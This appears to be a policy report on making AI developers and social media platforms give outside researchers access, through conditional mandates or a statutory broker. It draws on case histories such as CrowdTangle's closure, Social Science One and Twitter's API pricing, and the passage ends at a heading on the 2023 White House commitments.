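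Recent American bills would impose a duty from the start. The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Whether the duty applies would depend on a company's size and spending, not on how well it has cooperated. The Massachusetts Senate voted in July to require outside testing of the most capable models (Mendelsohn, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, 2026). In early December the measure was still stuck in negotiations with the state's House, whose version had no such provision.

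A conditional mandate might be easier to pass than one that covers every developer, since cooperative developers would have less reason to oppose it. But if large developers are willing to support mandatory audits, as OpenAI now is, legislators may see little need for the more complicated option.

### How a trigger for AI could work

The law would first have to define non-participation. Glachant's model is a reason to define it by the access a developer actually gives, not by whether it has signed an agreement. The definition should not depend on how well a model performs in researchers' tests. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. It is much easier to establish whether researchers got into the system at all. A workable definition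 might cover a developer that:

- does not reach an agreement with an approved intermediary within six months of becoming large enough for the law to cover it
- ends an agreement, or lets one lapse, without a replacement
- gives less than a minimum level of access, which a regulator can update as research methods change
- rejects projects that the intermediary has approved, without a security reason that an independent reviewer accepts

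Small developers need separate treatment, because they may stay out for lack of staff, as many small US airlines did with voluntary safety programmes. The law could exempt them with a size threshold. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, applies its heavier duties only to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

Someone must then declare that a developer is not taking part. The intermediary knows the facts best, but it depends on developers for access and may be reluctant to accuse one. A government agency depends less on developers but is more exposed to political pressure. Staff at the US government's AI testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An administration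 with the power to impose a burdensome duty on one company might use it against a critic or spare an ally.

Dividing the job between the intermediary and an independent regulator would be safer. The intermediary could publish the facts on a fixed schedule, so that reporting a problem would not look like an attack. The duty would then begin automatically after a set period unless the regulator gave public reasons for stopping it. The developer could appeal to a court. This would raise p, because an official who wanted to protect a company would have to do so openly.

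The duty should also start quickly. In the numerical example, where p is 0.7, the developer stays only if the duty would arrive within about eleven months. If the duty were certain, the limit would be about 23 months. The regulator should therefore write the detailed rules before anyone refuses, and a developer that already gives access should have to continue while it appeals, so that it can't use a long court case to delay the duty.

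Segerson and Wu found that applying their tax retroactively, to the first period in which farmers missed the target, removed the advantage of waiting. It also stopped farmers from relying on one another to do the work. An AI law could do something similar by requiring a developer to preserve its models and test records from the day it refuses access. Once the duty took effect, researchers could study the models the developer had released in the meantime, so refusing would only delay their findings.

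The law also needs to let developers return to voluntary participation, since tit-for-tat depends on forgiveness. But if signing a new agreement were enough to end the duty, a developer could leave after each embarrassing study and return when the attention had passed. It would be better to lift the duty only after the developer has provided good access for a period, perhaps two years.

A developer that formally stays in but reduces access would be the hardest to catch. The intermediary could publish how long researchers wait, how many projects the developer rejects, what it charges, how early researchers see new models and how often it redacts their reports. A regulator could compare these figures with the legal minimum and with the developer's past record. It could first warn the developer privately, then publicly. If waiting times were the problem, it could next impose a binding deadline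 for new projects. It could reserve the full duty for a developer that still did not improve. These escalating steps follow Braithwaite's pyramid, and a regulator would more readily take a modest first step than a drastic one.

Some erosion would not show up in these figures. Researchers who expect a refusal may stop applying, which would lower the rejection rate. The intermediary could check for this by surveying researchers who had dropped a project or never applied. A count of redactions also would not show which ones were justified, so an independent reviewer with the right security clearance would have to read the full text.

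## The case for a statutory duty to supply a designated broker

Under a conditional mandate, a developer controls access until someone shows that it has withdrawn or reduced that access. Supporters of a statutory duty to supply a designated broker want to limit that control from the start. They argue that research cannot be independent if the company can take access away, because the most important findings are often the ones the company least wants.

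The most detailed designs for such a duty concern social media. Members of the US Congress have introduced several versions of one bill since 2022, and the UK Parliament gave ministers a power to impose such a duty in 2025.

### The argument from unwelcome findings

Nathaniel Persily moved towards this position after he helped design Social Science One, the voluntary partnership with Facebook. In 2021 he published a draft bill that would have the US Federal Trade Commission set data-sharing requirements for large platforms.

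British academics make a similar case. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Enabling Data-Driven Research for Evidence-Based Interventions* reports that most of the research programmes platforms once offered have gone, and concludes that reliable research into online safety is now "practically impossible". Katharine Dommett, who studies digital politics, complains in the Social Platforms Data Access Taskforce's *Social Media Data Access to Reduce Online Harms* (2026) that "we are reliant on what they choose to share". The taskforce also points to lawsuits that compelled disclosure of how often platforms knew of harms linked to their products. Researchers did not routinely have access to that evidence through voluntary sharing.

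In a 2024 report for Mozilla, Harrington and Vermeulen apply the argument to AI. They write that developers act as gatekeepers and so can "prioritise research that aligns with internal priorities or is less commercially threatening". They ask policymakers to create an access programme with an independent mediator.

Several organisations had already asked the US government for something similar. NTIA, a branch of the Commerce Department, summarises their comments in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024). The AI Policy and Governance Working Group, a group of academics, wanted the government to "mandate access to the technical infrastructure" of AI systems that could have serious consequences. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models also recommended mandated access, but mediated by the provider's consent, which could restore the veto that a mandate is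 supposed to remove.

A developer's veto can distort the published record even if the developer uses it sparingly. Suppose researchers propose 100 studies of a model, and 40 of them would find a serious fault. If the developer rejects half of those 40 and approves everything else, 80 studies go ahead and 20 find a fault. Faults then appear in 25% of published studies instead of 40%. Readers can't correct for this unless they know which projects the developer rejected and why. Researchers who avoid awkward questions to keep their access would distort the record further.

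The argument is weaker for research that needs only an ordinary account, because a developer has less control over who does that research. The argument also doesn't establish that a law would work better, because a company that dislikes a line of research can respond to a legal request slowly or with poor data.

### The US bill: two agencies in place of a broker

The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2023) would divide a broker's work between the FTC and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research. The data would go straight from the company to the researcher. The process would work as follows:

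1. A researcher at a US university or nonprofit applies to the NSF, which judges the project's scientific merit. The project must be noncommercial and in the public interest, and must have satisfied any ethics review it needs.
2. The NSF consults the FTC and decides which data the project needs. The company must be able to supply them without undue burden. Private messages, biometric data and precise locations are off limits.
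3. The FTC sets privacy and security safeguards, which can include a secure computing environment and a log of every key the researcher presses.
4. The company can appeal to the two agencies on three grounds: that it cannot provide the data, that access would seriously endanger security or users' privacy, or that the safeguards are too weak.
5. If the approval stands, the company must give access. It can cut a researcher off during a project only if it reasonably believes that the researcher is breaking the safeguards, and the FTC then reviews its decision.
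6. The FTC checks the analysis before publication for personal information and trade secrets.

A platform could not appeal on the ground of embarrassment. According to Lima's report on the 2022 version, *Tech companies may have to cough up research data under this bill*, a platform that refused an approved request would risk liability. In return, the 2023 bill would protect companies from lawsuits arising solely from releasing data under the scheme. It would also stop government bodies from seeking the data from researchers.

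The bill takes publication control away from the company but gives some of it to a federal agency. It also bars judicial review of decisions about which projects qualify. Companies could not delay studies by suing over approvals, but researchers whom the agencies wrongly rejected could not go to court either.

Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced the current version, the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), in December 2025. It keeps the NSF route and would also make platforms publish information such as an ad library and descriptions of their recommendation algorithms, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). Its supporters include Brandon Silverman, the founder of CrowdTangle, a post-tracking tool that Meta bought and later closed. In August 2026, the bill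 tracker ModernAction listed the bill's referral to a Senate committee as the latest action.

### The UK: a power that ministers have not used

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, compared ways of widening access in *Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025). The government could clarify existing law, require companies to run access schemes themselves, or give legal powers to an independent intermediary. Ofcom described several forms that an intermediary could take:

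| Model | Where the data stay | What researchers can get | What the company still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | With the company | Data the company makes available, mostly public | Which data it offers and in what form |
| Notice to service | With the company | Specific datasets on request, including private data | It can object, for example on security grounds |
| Virtual repository | With the company, behind the intermediary's interface | Agreed data, possibly in real time | Hosting, so changes to its service can disrupt studies |
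| Local repository | With the intermediary | Agreed data that the company transfers at intervals | Future transfers, but not data already deposited |

The notice model is the closest to a broker for closed AI models. A researcher sends the intermediary a proposal that names the data and the form of access. The intermediary vets the researcher and the project, and the company checks the request for trade secrets and security risks. The intermediary and the company then decide on the request together, and the intermediary mediates any dispute. Ofcom warns that a weak intermediary would leave companies with significant discretion to reject requests. A statutory duty would therefore need someone who can overrule the company as well as mediate.

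The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* lets ministers write regulations requiring online services to provide information for independent research into online safety. The regulations can create a body to run the scheme, require researchers and companies to pay fees, and provide for fines. They can create criminal offences and give investigators powers to enter and inspect premises. They cannot require a company to break data protection law or hand over legally privileged material. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the first set of regulations.

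The power took full effect in August 2025. In March 2026 a minister confirmed that the government had not yet published a consultation on how to use it (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Internet*). The taskforce's final report in September recommended a statutory intermediary (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). The report's lead author acknowledged that the intermediary's governance, funding and technical design were still undecided (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online*). No regulations appear to have followed, so British researchers still depend on what companies offer.

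### How a model differs from a data file

Neither design would give researchers access to AI models in general. The US bill covers platforms where users share content with one another, and the UK power covers regulated online services and research into online safety. A duty for AI would probably need its own statute, and there seems to be no detailed public design for one. Drafters could reuse many parts of the platform schemes, but access to a model raises some new problems.

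A dataset stays the same after a company hands over a copy, and it costs little to reuse. A closed model usually runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can change or retire it halfway through a study, and every query uses computing power. The developer could also give researchers a different version from the one its customers use. A broker would need a way to detect this, perhaps by comparing answers from both versions or checking a digital fingerprint of the weights.

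The risks also differ. A leak of social media data mainly harms the people it describes, whereas a thief who obtains a model's weights has the product itself, including any dangerous abilities. A study's results can be dangerous too, for instance if it tests whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

These differences make Ofcom's choice between repositories harder. If a broker held its own copy of the weights, researchers could continue their work after a developer withdrew, but the broker would become a target for spies and criminals. Keeping the weights with the developer would be safer, but the developer could interrupt access. A reasonable compromise would leave the weights with the developer and require it to keep each retired version available for a fixed period, perhaps three years.

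### What a duty on AI developers would have to settle

The law would have to specify which models it covers. Harrington and Vermeulen found in 2024 that most developers did not document changes to their models well enough for researchers to reproduce one another's work. Researchers also often had no access to base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, or to the filters that block certain requests and answers. A duty could cover documentation, base models and filters, and require developers to give notice before they change or retire a version.

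The depth of access should depend on the project. GovAI, a research organisation, proposed to NTIA a research API with tiers based on trust. An accredited researcher might get high query limits and the ability to fine-tune a model, while only a few projects would get access to its internals. Some safety questions would still require the deepest tier. The Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew, told NTIA that evaluators should be able to simulate what an attacker could do with a stolen model.

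Of the data the duty would cover, usage logs are the most like the data used in social media research, and they raise the same privacy problems. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers shared no information about how people used their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published studies of their own users, but the companies chose the questions. The US bill excludes private messages between users. Extending this exclusion to conversations with chatbots in an AI law would rule out some of the most useful evidence. Legislators could instead let researchers run code on the logs and receive only aggregate results, as OpenMined's software does.

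Staff time is harder to require by statute. A law can require a named contact, adequate documentation and answers within, say, ten working days, but it can't make engineers helpful. A developer that resents the duty could weaken it most by providing unhelpful support.

The broker would then pass access to accredited researchers. The US bill's restriction to American universities and nonprofits would make vetting easier, but it would exclude commercial testing firms and most foreign academics, some of whom have relevant skills. An AI law could admit these groups to the lower tiers and apply stricter checks to the higher ones.

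The US bill's grounds for refusal would suit an AI law fairly well. Such a law could add another ground, that the study's results would be too dangerous for the proposed setting. The developer would have to give evidence, and someone else would decide. Under Ofcom's design, an intermediary could also suggest a modified request, which might allow a project to go ahead if its risk is real but avoidable.

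A levy on large developers could pay for the broker. Each developer could also provide a fixed allowance of free computing, with researchers paying for anything beyond it. Without the allowance, a developer could comply with the law but charge more than most academics can afford. The allowance would be fixed because a few expensive projects could otherwise use up computing that the developer needs for its customers.

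The broker should decide what gets published, after giving the developer a short period to comment. It could remove personal information, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and delay a report while the developer fixes a serious flaw. But reviewers would often need the developer's advice on what counts as a trade secret, so the developer would keep some influence.

### Leaks, capture and bottlenecks

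Ofcom accepts that a central store of data would attract attackers and that combining data from several companies would make it easier to identify individuals. Leaving data and weights with the companies reduces both risks. It doesn't prevent an approved researcher from misusing what they learn, and that risk may justify refusing some otherwise good projects that need access to a model's internals.

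A broker might also become too close to the companies it deals with. It would rely on their staff for technical explanations, and its own employees might hope to work for them. If developers paid it directly, they could threaten its budget. A levy collected by a regulator under a fixed formula would remove that threat, but staff could still move to the industry. A broker would also face the same political pressure as an agency enforcing a conditional mandate. Fixed terms of office, published decisions and an outside appeal body would help against both kinds of pressure. Ofcom notes that an intermediary running its own repository would need an outside mediator anyway, since it would be a party to many of the disputes.

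If a single broker is slow, underfunded or wrong about a project, researchers have no alternative. Harrington and Vermeulen warn against giving all external research to one organisation, partly because of such bottlenecks. The law could designate two or three brokers that share a system for accrediting researchers. It should also leave voluntary programmes and ordinary use of public models in place. Working with several brokers would take developers more time, but one broker's mistakes would affect researchers less.

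### Challenges under US law

American developers could argue that a duty violates the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. Courts are generally more willing to let governments require plain facts about a product than to let them make a company express opinions. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), a federal appeals court found that X was likely to succeed against parts of a California law that made platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. A duty to let outsiders query a model should be easier to defend, because the researchers write the report. A duty to describe the model's social dangers would be closer to the California law. Developers might also argue that a model's answers are their own speech.

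Property claims could be more serious. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for which the government must pay compensation if it takes them. Monsanto had no claim over data it had submitted to obtain a pesticide licence, knowing how the government could use them. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a comparable benefit. A legislature therefore could not safely assume that developers give up property claims over their secrets by selling access to a model. Strict confidentiality would weaken a developer's claim, since its secrets would keep most of their value.

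The legal risk also depends on the form of access. In Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken property by giving union organisers a right to enter farms, though it left room for health and safety inspections. Developers could make the same argument against a law that put academics in their offices. Remote queries through a broker are less like a physical intrusion, so a statute may be legally safest if it requires less than the employee-like access that METR has under contract.

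Companies resist compulsory disclosure outside the United States too. In October 2026 a UK court took up several technology companies' claims against Ofcom's new rolling programme of data requests (Crane, 2026, in *Amy Rogers KC, Christopher Knight KC, Rupert Paines and Hannah Slarks*). Meta, TikTok and X were contesting demands for detailed figures on content moderation (Hutchinson, 2026, in *Social media platforms resist U.K. safety disclosures*). Companies might fight harder against a duty to admit researchers who intend to publish than against giving such figures to a regulator.

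### The cost to small developers

A small developer might have to take engineers off its product to prepare documentation and support researchers. *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act*, from the technology trade association blog Project DISCO, criticises the "potentially very broad scope" of the UK power. The US bill avoids much of this problem by covering only platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users.

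The number of users is a poor threshold for AI, because a small company can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. A law could use development spending instead, as the FRONTIER Act does, and cover smaller developers only if their models reach a defined level of capability. The broker could provide these smaller developers with secure software and standard contracts. Ofcom expects that buying privacy tools centrally would cost less than each company building its own, but the saving is uncertain because Ofcom did not estimate the costs of any of its models for researcher access in detail.

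### Where the three positions part

Supporters of voluntary participation, a conditional mandate and a statutory duty disagree on five points that evidence could help to settle:

1. Voluntary access may or may not survive inconvenience. If it does, a law has less to add.
2. AI developers may behave differently from social media companies. Many of their employees worry about safety, and their business customers may want outside assurance. But they face intense competition, and their secrets are more valuable.
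3. A threat of regulation may fade once companies have made their promises, which would undermine the case for a conditional mandate.
4. A legal duty may not deliver usable access. Companies can delay, dispute the scope of requests or supply poor data, and a regulator may lack the staff or the will to stop them.
5. Legislators may be unable to enact a duty for AI, or to keep it. If companies can block, weaken or overturn the law, a less ambitious arrangement that starts now could give researchers more access.

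## How voluntary research access fared at social media companies

Social media companies have a much longer record of voluntary access than AI developers do. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the years after about 2010 as a "golden age", when many platforms offered APIs that researchers could use, though the companies had built them mainly for businesses and app developers. Facebook restricted its main API in 2018. Three other sources that researchers relied on heavily, CrowdTangle and the APIs of Twitter and Reddit, closed or became much more expensive in 2023 and 2024.

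### CrowdTangle and its users

CrowdTangle was a search tool for public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur founded it in 2011, and their early clients included CNN and BuzzFeed. Facebook bought it in 2016 and made it free, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Meta Is Getting Rid of CrowdTangle* (2024). Users could search for a topic, see how many likes, comments and shares each post had, and follow a list of accounts over time. The tool mainly covered pages and groups with more than 25,000 followers. It did not show how many people had seen a post, or anything about their age or sex.

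Facebook encouraged outsiders to use CrowdTangle, and tens of thousands did. Silverman (2022) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Brandon Silverman* that the CrowdTangle team helped election boards across the United States look for misleading voting information in 2020. The Philippine news site Rappler used the tool to find accounts that were spreading disinformation before an election. Other researchers used it to uncover Russian-linked influence operations in Africa. A Google Scholar search for "CrowdTangle" returned 2,740 papers, according to *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024).

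### The argument over engagement and reach

In 2020 Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, set up an automated Twitter account that used CrowdTangle data. Every day it listed the ten link posts from American Facebook pages with the most likes, comments and shares combined. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino regularly dominated the list.

Facebook executives objected that engagement was a poor measure of popularity, and preferred reach, the number of people who see a post. The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a news article reaches a million people and 10,000 react, while a partisan post reaches 200,000 and 40,000 react. The partisan post has four times the engagement but a fifth of the audience.

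Facebook had a reasonable point, but reach can mislead too. In 2021 the company began publishing reports on its most widely viewed content. They measured a website's reach by counting the accounts that had seen at least one link to it during the quarter. The Markup (2021) applied the same measure to data from its own panel of Facebook users and got similar results, with mainstream sites reaching the most people. But the measure counts someone who saw one link the same as someone who saw hundreds. Outsiders could not settle the argument because only Facebook had complete data on reach.

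Some executives proposed adding reach to CrowdTangle. Silverman replied that when his team tried this, false stories rose to the top of those lists as well. "Reach leaderboard isn't a total win from a comms point of view," he wrote, in an email that Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces from Roose's reporting. The executives who prevailed wanted Facebook to publish selected data in its own reports instead of giving outsiders the tools to find it.

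*Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021) reported that Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in April 2021, moving the tool under the group responsible for fighting misinformation and hate speech and reassigning some of the staff. A company spokesperson said the aim was to integrate CrowdTangle better with other work on transparency, according to Axios' *Facebook's "see no evil" strategy*. But Brian Boland, a vice-president who had overseen CrowdTangle and left the year before, told Roose that people "were enthusiastic about the transparency CrowdTangle provided until it became a problem."

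Silverman left that October. He testified that by May 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) had stopped admitting new users to CrowdTangle and had released no major update for more than a year. His team of more than 50 people had moved to other projects or left the company. CrowdTangle was still formally open, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meta has pulled the plug on CrowdTangle* (2024) describes it as "regularly unusable" after Meta reduced support.

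### The shutdown

On 14 March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle on 14 August, less than three months before the US presidential election. In May the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024) and dozens of other groups and researchers asked Mark Zuckerberg to keep it running until at least 31 January 2025. They argued that thousands of researchers could not move to a complicated new system within a few months. More than 50,000 people signed letters and petitions, according to *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (Kerr, 2024). The European Commission and a bipartisan group of US lawmakers also raised concerns. Meta added CrowdTangle dashboards for each EU country but kept to its deadline.

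Meta argued that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture and that its replacement, the Content Library, was more comprehensive. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, said that CrowdTangle "only measures a narrow cake slice of a cake slice". In *Meta shuts down data tool widely used by journalists* (Axios, 2024), he said that the company had pulled back after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said Meta was now building research tools methodically to make its relations with researchers more stable. Meta also wrote in its closure notice, *CrowdTangle* (2024), that it had designed the Library to help it meet new regulatory requirements.

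Clegg also called CrowdTangle a "degrading tool", but Meta itself had stopped investing in it. He said it was built for "a wholly different purpose", which is true, but Facebook later promoted it for research. Alice Marwick, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Engadget that Facebook employees had trained her and her colleagues to use it (*Meta killed CrowdTangle, an 'invaluable' research tool*).

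### How the replacement compares

Proof News, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute compared the two tools for Columbia Journalism Review shortly before the shutdown. They found that the Library had fewer features on eleven key topics. For instance, it did not let users track a post's performance over time or see how a custom list of accounts was doing. But the Library covered more accounts and offered view counts, short videos and the text of comments.

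| | CrowdTangle | Content Library, mid-2024 | Content Library, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Anyone, until Meta stopped admitting new users | Approved researchers at universities and nonprofits, including nonprofit newsrooms | The same groups |
| Accounts covered | Mainly large public pages, groups and profiles | Pages and groups, plus personal profiles with many followers | Also personal profiles with 100 or more followers, and public channels on WhatsApp |
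| What users could download | Any public data in its system | Posts from widely known people and organisations | Posts from Facebook pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes, and from profiles and Instagram accounts that are verified or have at least 25,000 followers |
| Everything else | Not applicable | Analysis inside a secure computing environment | Analysis inside a secure computing environment |

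The most immediate loss was in the number of users. Engadget reported that "several hundred" researchers had access to the Library when CrowdTangle closed. In a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research that May, only four of the 11 respondents who had applied to the Library had gained access (Iyer, 2024, *Researchers Consider the Impact of Meta's CrowdTangle Shutdown*). The survey had just 36 respondents, and some applications may still have been in progress. Commercial newsrooms, which had produced much of the coverage that embarrassed Facebook, could not apply at all.

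The Library has since become much more complete. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran an automated account that browsed Instagram's Explore feed for almost four months before the 2024 US election. They recorded everything Instagram sent to the browser and worked out how much of it the Library would give a researcher. Their main figure is about half of the posts, but that reflects an old rule that covered only accounts with at least 25,000 followers. Meta lowered the threshold to 1,000 followers in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. These changes raise the share of recorded posts that came from eligible accounts to 89% and then to 98%.

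Coverage overstates researchers' access, though, because they can see many posts that they cannot download. About half of the posts in the audit came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, so researchers would have to leave them in the secure environment unless the account was verified. The Library also supplies only 100 of the 236 data fields that Instagram sends to a browser with a post. Some of the missing fields appear to record fact-checks, content warnings and limits on a post's distribution, which researchers would need in order to study Meta's own decisions. Bekavac and Mayer had to infer this from the fields' names, however, and some of the missing fields may be of little use.

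Query limits further restrict some studies. Researchers can retrieve up to 500,000 comments a week, but the ten most commented posts in the audit each had between 240,000 and 3.2 million. Meta's own secure environment deletes a researcher's working data on the first of each month, as Bruns and Vodden (2026) explain in *The Challenges of Working with Platform Data from Clean Room Environments*. This makes it hard to follow a topic over a long period. Researchers can search and filter posts on the Library's website without programming, but only those who can code in Python or R can do deeper analysis in the secure environment.

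The Library's publication rules are fairly permissive. Meta (2026) asks researchers to notify it when they publish, but does not require approval or ask to see manuscripts first. Researchers gained wider coverage and kept the freedom to publish, but far fewer people could use the data, and those who could were able to export less of it. European regulators have preliminarily found Meta's arrangements inadequate.

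### Social Science One: an intermediary without leverage

Facebook gave CrowdTangle's users access directly, so the case doesn't show whether an intermediary would have protected that access. The closest test is Social Science One, which Facebook and academics announced in April 2018, weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke. Independent scholars were to choose the projects and Facebook was to supply the data. Charitable foundations paid for the research.

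Facebook took almost two years to supply the main dataset, largely because of disputes over how to protect users' privacy. In August 2019 the funders threatened to wind down their support unless Facebook delivered the data by the end of September. Facebook released the full dataset in February 2020, describing web links that people had shared on Facebook and how many users had viewed or clicked on them. The company added random noise to the figures to stop anyone from working out what an individual had done. This also made small effects harder to detect. Mimizuka and colleagues write that the data were less useful than Facebook had promised.

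In September 2021 it emerged that half of the data was missing because of an error at Facebook. The company had left out Americans whose political leanings it could not infer, so the dataset overrepresented politically active people. By then, researchers had been using it for more than a year and a half.

The intermediary improved one part of the process by having academics, not Facebook, choose who would receive the data. But it could not make Facebook deliver on time, and it failed to catch a serious error in the data. The funders' threat to withdraw may have hurried the company along, but it was weak because the researchers would have lost their grants, while Facebook would have lost mainly some goodwill. A broker for AI models would have the same problem if it could respond to delays only by closing the programme.

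### The 2020 election studies

Facebook tried a closer collaboration for the 2020 US election. Outside academics and company researchers jointly designed experiments on how Facebook and Instagram affected people's political attitudes. Facebook did not pay the academics, who had the final say over what the papers concluded. But only company staff could work with the raw data.

The project also appointed an outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He judged the research rigorous but described the arrangement as "independence by permission". The academics could report what they found, but they depended on Facebook for the data and for knowing what other data existed, so they could not ask for records they did not know about.

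The collaboration produced important experiments that outsiders could not have run alone. The first papers found that changing people's feeds for three months had little measurable effect on their political attitudes, so they were not a hard test of how Meta would respond to bad news. Mimizuka and colleagues report that no comparable project has followed. Other researchers can still apply to use the data that Meta deposited in Michigan's Social Media Archive, but they cannot use it to study later versions of the product.

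### Twitter and Reddit in 2023

Twitter ended free access for researchers within months of a change of owner. The company had opened its API in 2006 and later gave academics a free version that supplied about 10 million tweets a month. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. In February 2023 the company told researchers that free access would end, as Dang reported for Reuters later that year.

The cheapest paid plan that let researchers read tweets cost $100 a month for 10,000 tweets. A plan for a million tweets cost $5,000 a month, and the largest packages cost $42,000 to $210,000 a month, according to Nieman Lab's *Among all of his mistakes, don't forget Elon Musk is singlehandedly crushing* (2023) and Mimizuka and colleagues. At the $5,000 plan's rate, the old free allowance would have cost $50,000 a month.

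Before the new prices took effect, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research collected reports that more than 250 projects were at risk and identified at least 76 long-term efforts, such as dashboards and software, that would end. That September, it surveyed 167 researchers, who reported 30 cancelled projects, 47 stalled ones, 27 that had moved to another platform and 47 that continued. Changes to the API were the most common reason for cancelling or pausing work. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023), the changes also disrupted Botometer, which detected automated accounts and which Musk had cited.

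Fear of legal action discouraged researchers too. In July 2023 the company, by then called X, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had published reports critical of it. In the coalition's survey, 62% of respondents said they worried about legal action over their findings or use of data. A safe harbor like the one Longpre and colleagues proposed for AI would address this fear but would not make the data affordable.

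The coalition was campaigning against the change and reached respondents through its own members and academic mailing lists, so its survey probably over-represents researchers whose work suffered. Publication counts are a useful check. *RIP Twitter API* identified 33,306 studies based on Twitter between 2006 and 2024. The number grew by roughly 25% a year until 2022, stagnated in 2023 and fell by 13% in 2024. If the earlier growth had continued, researchers would have published about 1.8 times as many studies in 2024 as they did. Growth might have slowed anyway, but some of the 2024 studies must have relied on data collected before the closure, so the full effect could be larger.

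Reddit's change was less drastic. From July 2023 it charged heavy users of its API $0.24 per 1,000 requests but kept a limited free tier. It had already cut off access for Pushshift, an outside archive that many researchers used to study the site. Even so, Reddit was the most popular alternative among researchers who planned to leave Twitter.

### Why the companies withdrew

Embarrassment best explains the decline of CrowdTangle. Facebook broke up the team after a year of argument about unflattering coverage. The company was highly profitable and Zuckerberg ran it throughout, so neither a shortage of money nor a new owner can explain the decision. Embarrassment explains the final closure less well, since Meta replaced CrowdTangle with a tool that covers more accounts and allows researchers to publish freely. But by then EU law required Meta to give researchers some access, so the replacement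 is poor evidence of what Meta would have done voluntarily.

Silverman testified that Facebook's competitors YouTube, TikTok, Telegram and Snapchat shared almost nothing and so avoided nearly all of the criticism that sharing brought. People inside Facebook often asked whether the company would be better off doing the same. He also said that the prospect of regulation encouraged companies to wait instead of acting early.

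Privacy is a more convincing explanation for Facebook's restrictions on its main API in 2018 and the delays at Social Science One. Bruns and Vodden argue that platforms used Cambridge Analytica as an excuse. CrowdTangle gives their suspicion some support, because it contained only public posts and Facebook expanded it for academics in the same year as the scandal. Privacy partly justifies the Library's limits on downloads, because a copy on a researcher's computer can remain after a user deletes the original post.

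Twitter's need for money and its change of owner are both likely reasons it ended free academic access to its API. A former employee told Reuters that the company did so because it urgently needed to raise revenue and cut costs. The new prices also applied to businesses and app developers, which suggests that critical studies were not the main target. But the company needed money so urgently partly because of how Musk had bought and run it, so the API decision alone doesn't show which cause mattered more. Twitter also stopped sending removal notices to the Lumen archive, and because this saved little money, it points more clearly to the change of owner.

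Reddit, which had a long-serving chief executive and no obvious research scandal, provides the clearest evidence that data became too valuable to give away. In 2023 its chief executive said that Reddit should not give its data free to some of the world's largest companies, and in early 2024 Google agreed to license it for a reported $60 million a year. Mimizuka and colleagues identify demand for AI training data as a wider cause of closures. This demand is a good reason to charge AI developers but a weaker one to restrict academics, since a company can vet academics and forbid them to pass the data on.

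Some of these causes would affect access to AI models more than others. An AI developer has the same reasons as Facebook to dislike bad publicity and to notice that secretive rivals avoid it. Commercial value matters too, because a competitor could train its own model on a large collection of another model's answers. Privacy is less of an obstacle, since most research on a model does not need data about its users. A change of owner or chief executive could end a voluntary arrangement at any company.

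### The programmes that nobody writes about

Closures attract more attention than programmes that continue. Hundreds of news stories and several open letters marked the end of CrowdTangle, and researchers held a mock funeral for it. Giglietto and Puschmann (2026), in *From the Wild West to the Walled Garden*, see a systemic pattern in the changes at Twitter, Meta and Reddit, but a list of well-known closures doesn't show how often programmes close.

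Some companies have maintained or expanded access. Google still supplies Lumen, Meta has twice widened the Library's coverage, and TikTok opened a research API in 2023, although with restrictive terms. In the survey by Mimizuka and colleagues, seven respondents said they already had access to YouTube data, compared with four each for X and the Meta Content Library. These numbers are too small to rank the companies. European law has required the largest platforms to give researchers access to public data since 2023, so that law may be the reason a programme is still open.

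A fair estimate would follow every programme open in a given year, perhaps 2018, and record prices, rejected applications, staff support and the number of active users as well as closures. Counting only open programmes would have made CrowdTangle look like a success until August 2024, more than three years after Facebook broke up the team that ran it.

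## How AI developers have kept their voluntary access promises

AI developers began making major public promises about outside testing only in 2023, so their record is much shorter than that of the social media companies. But some of their promises were specific enough to compare with what the developers did next.

### The 2023 White House commitments

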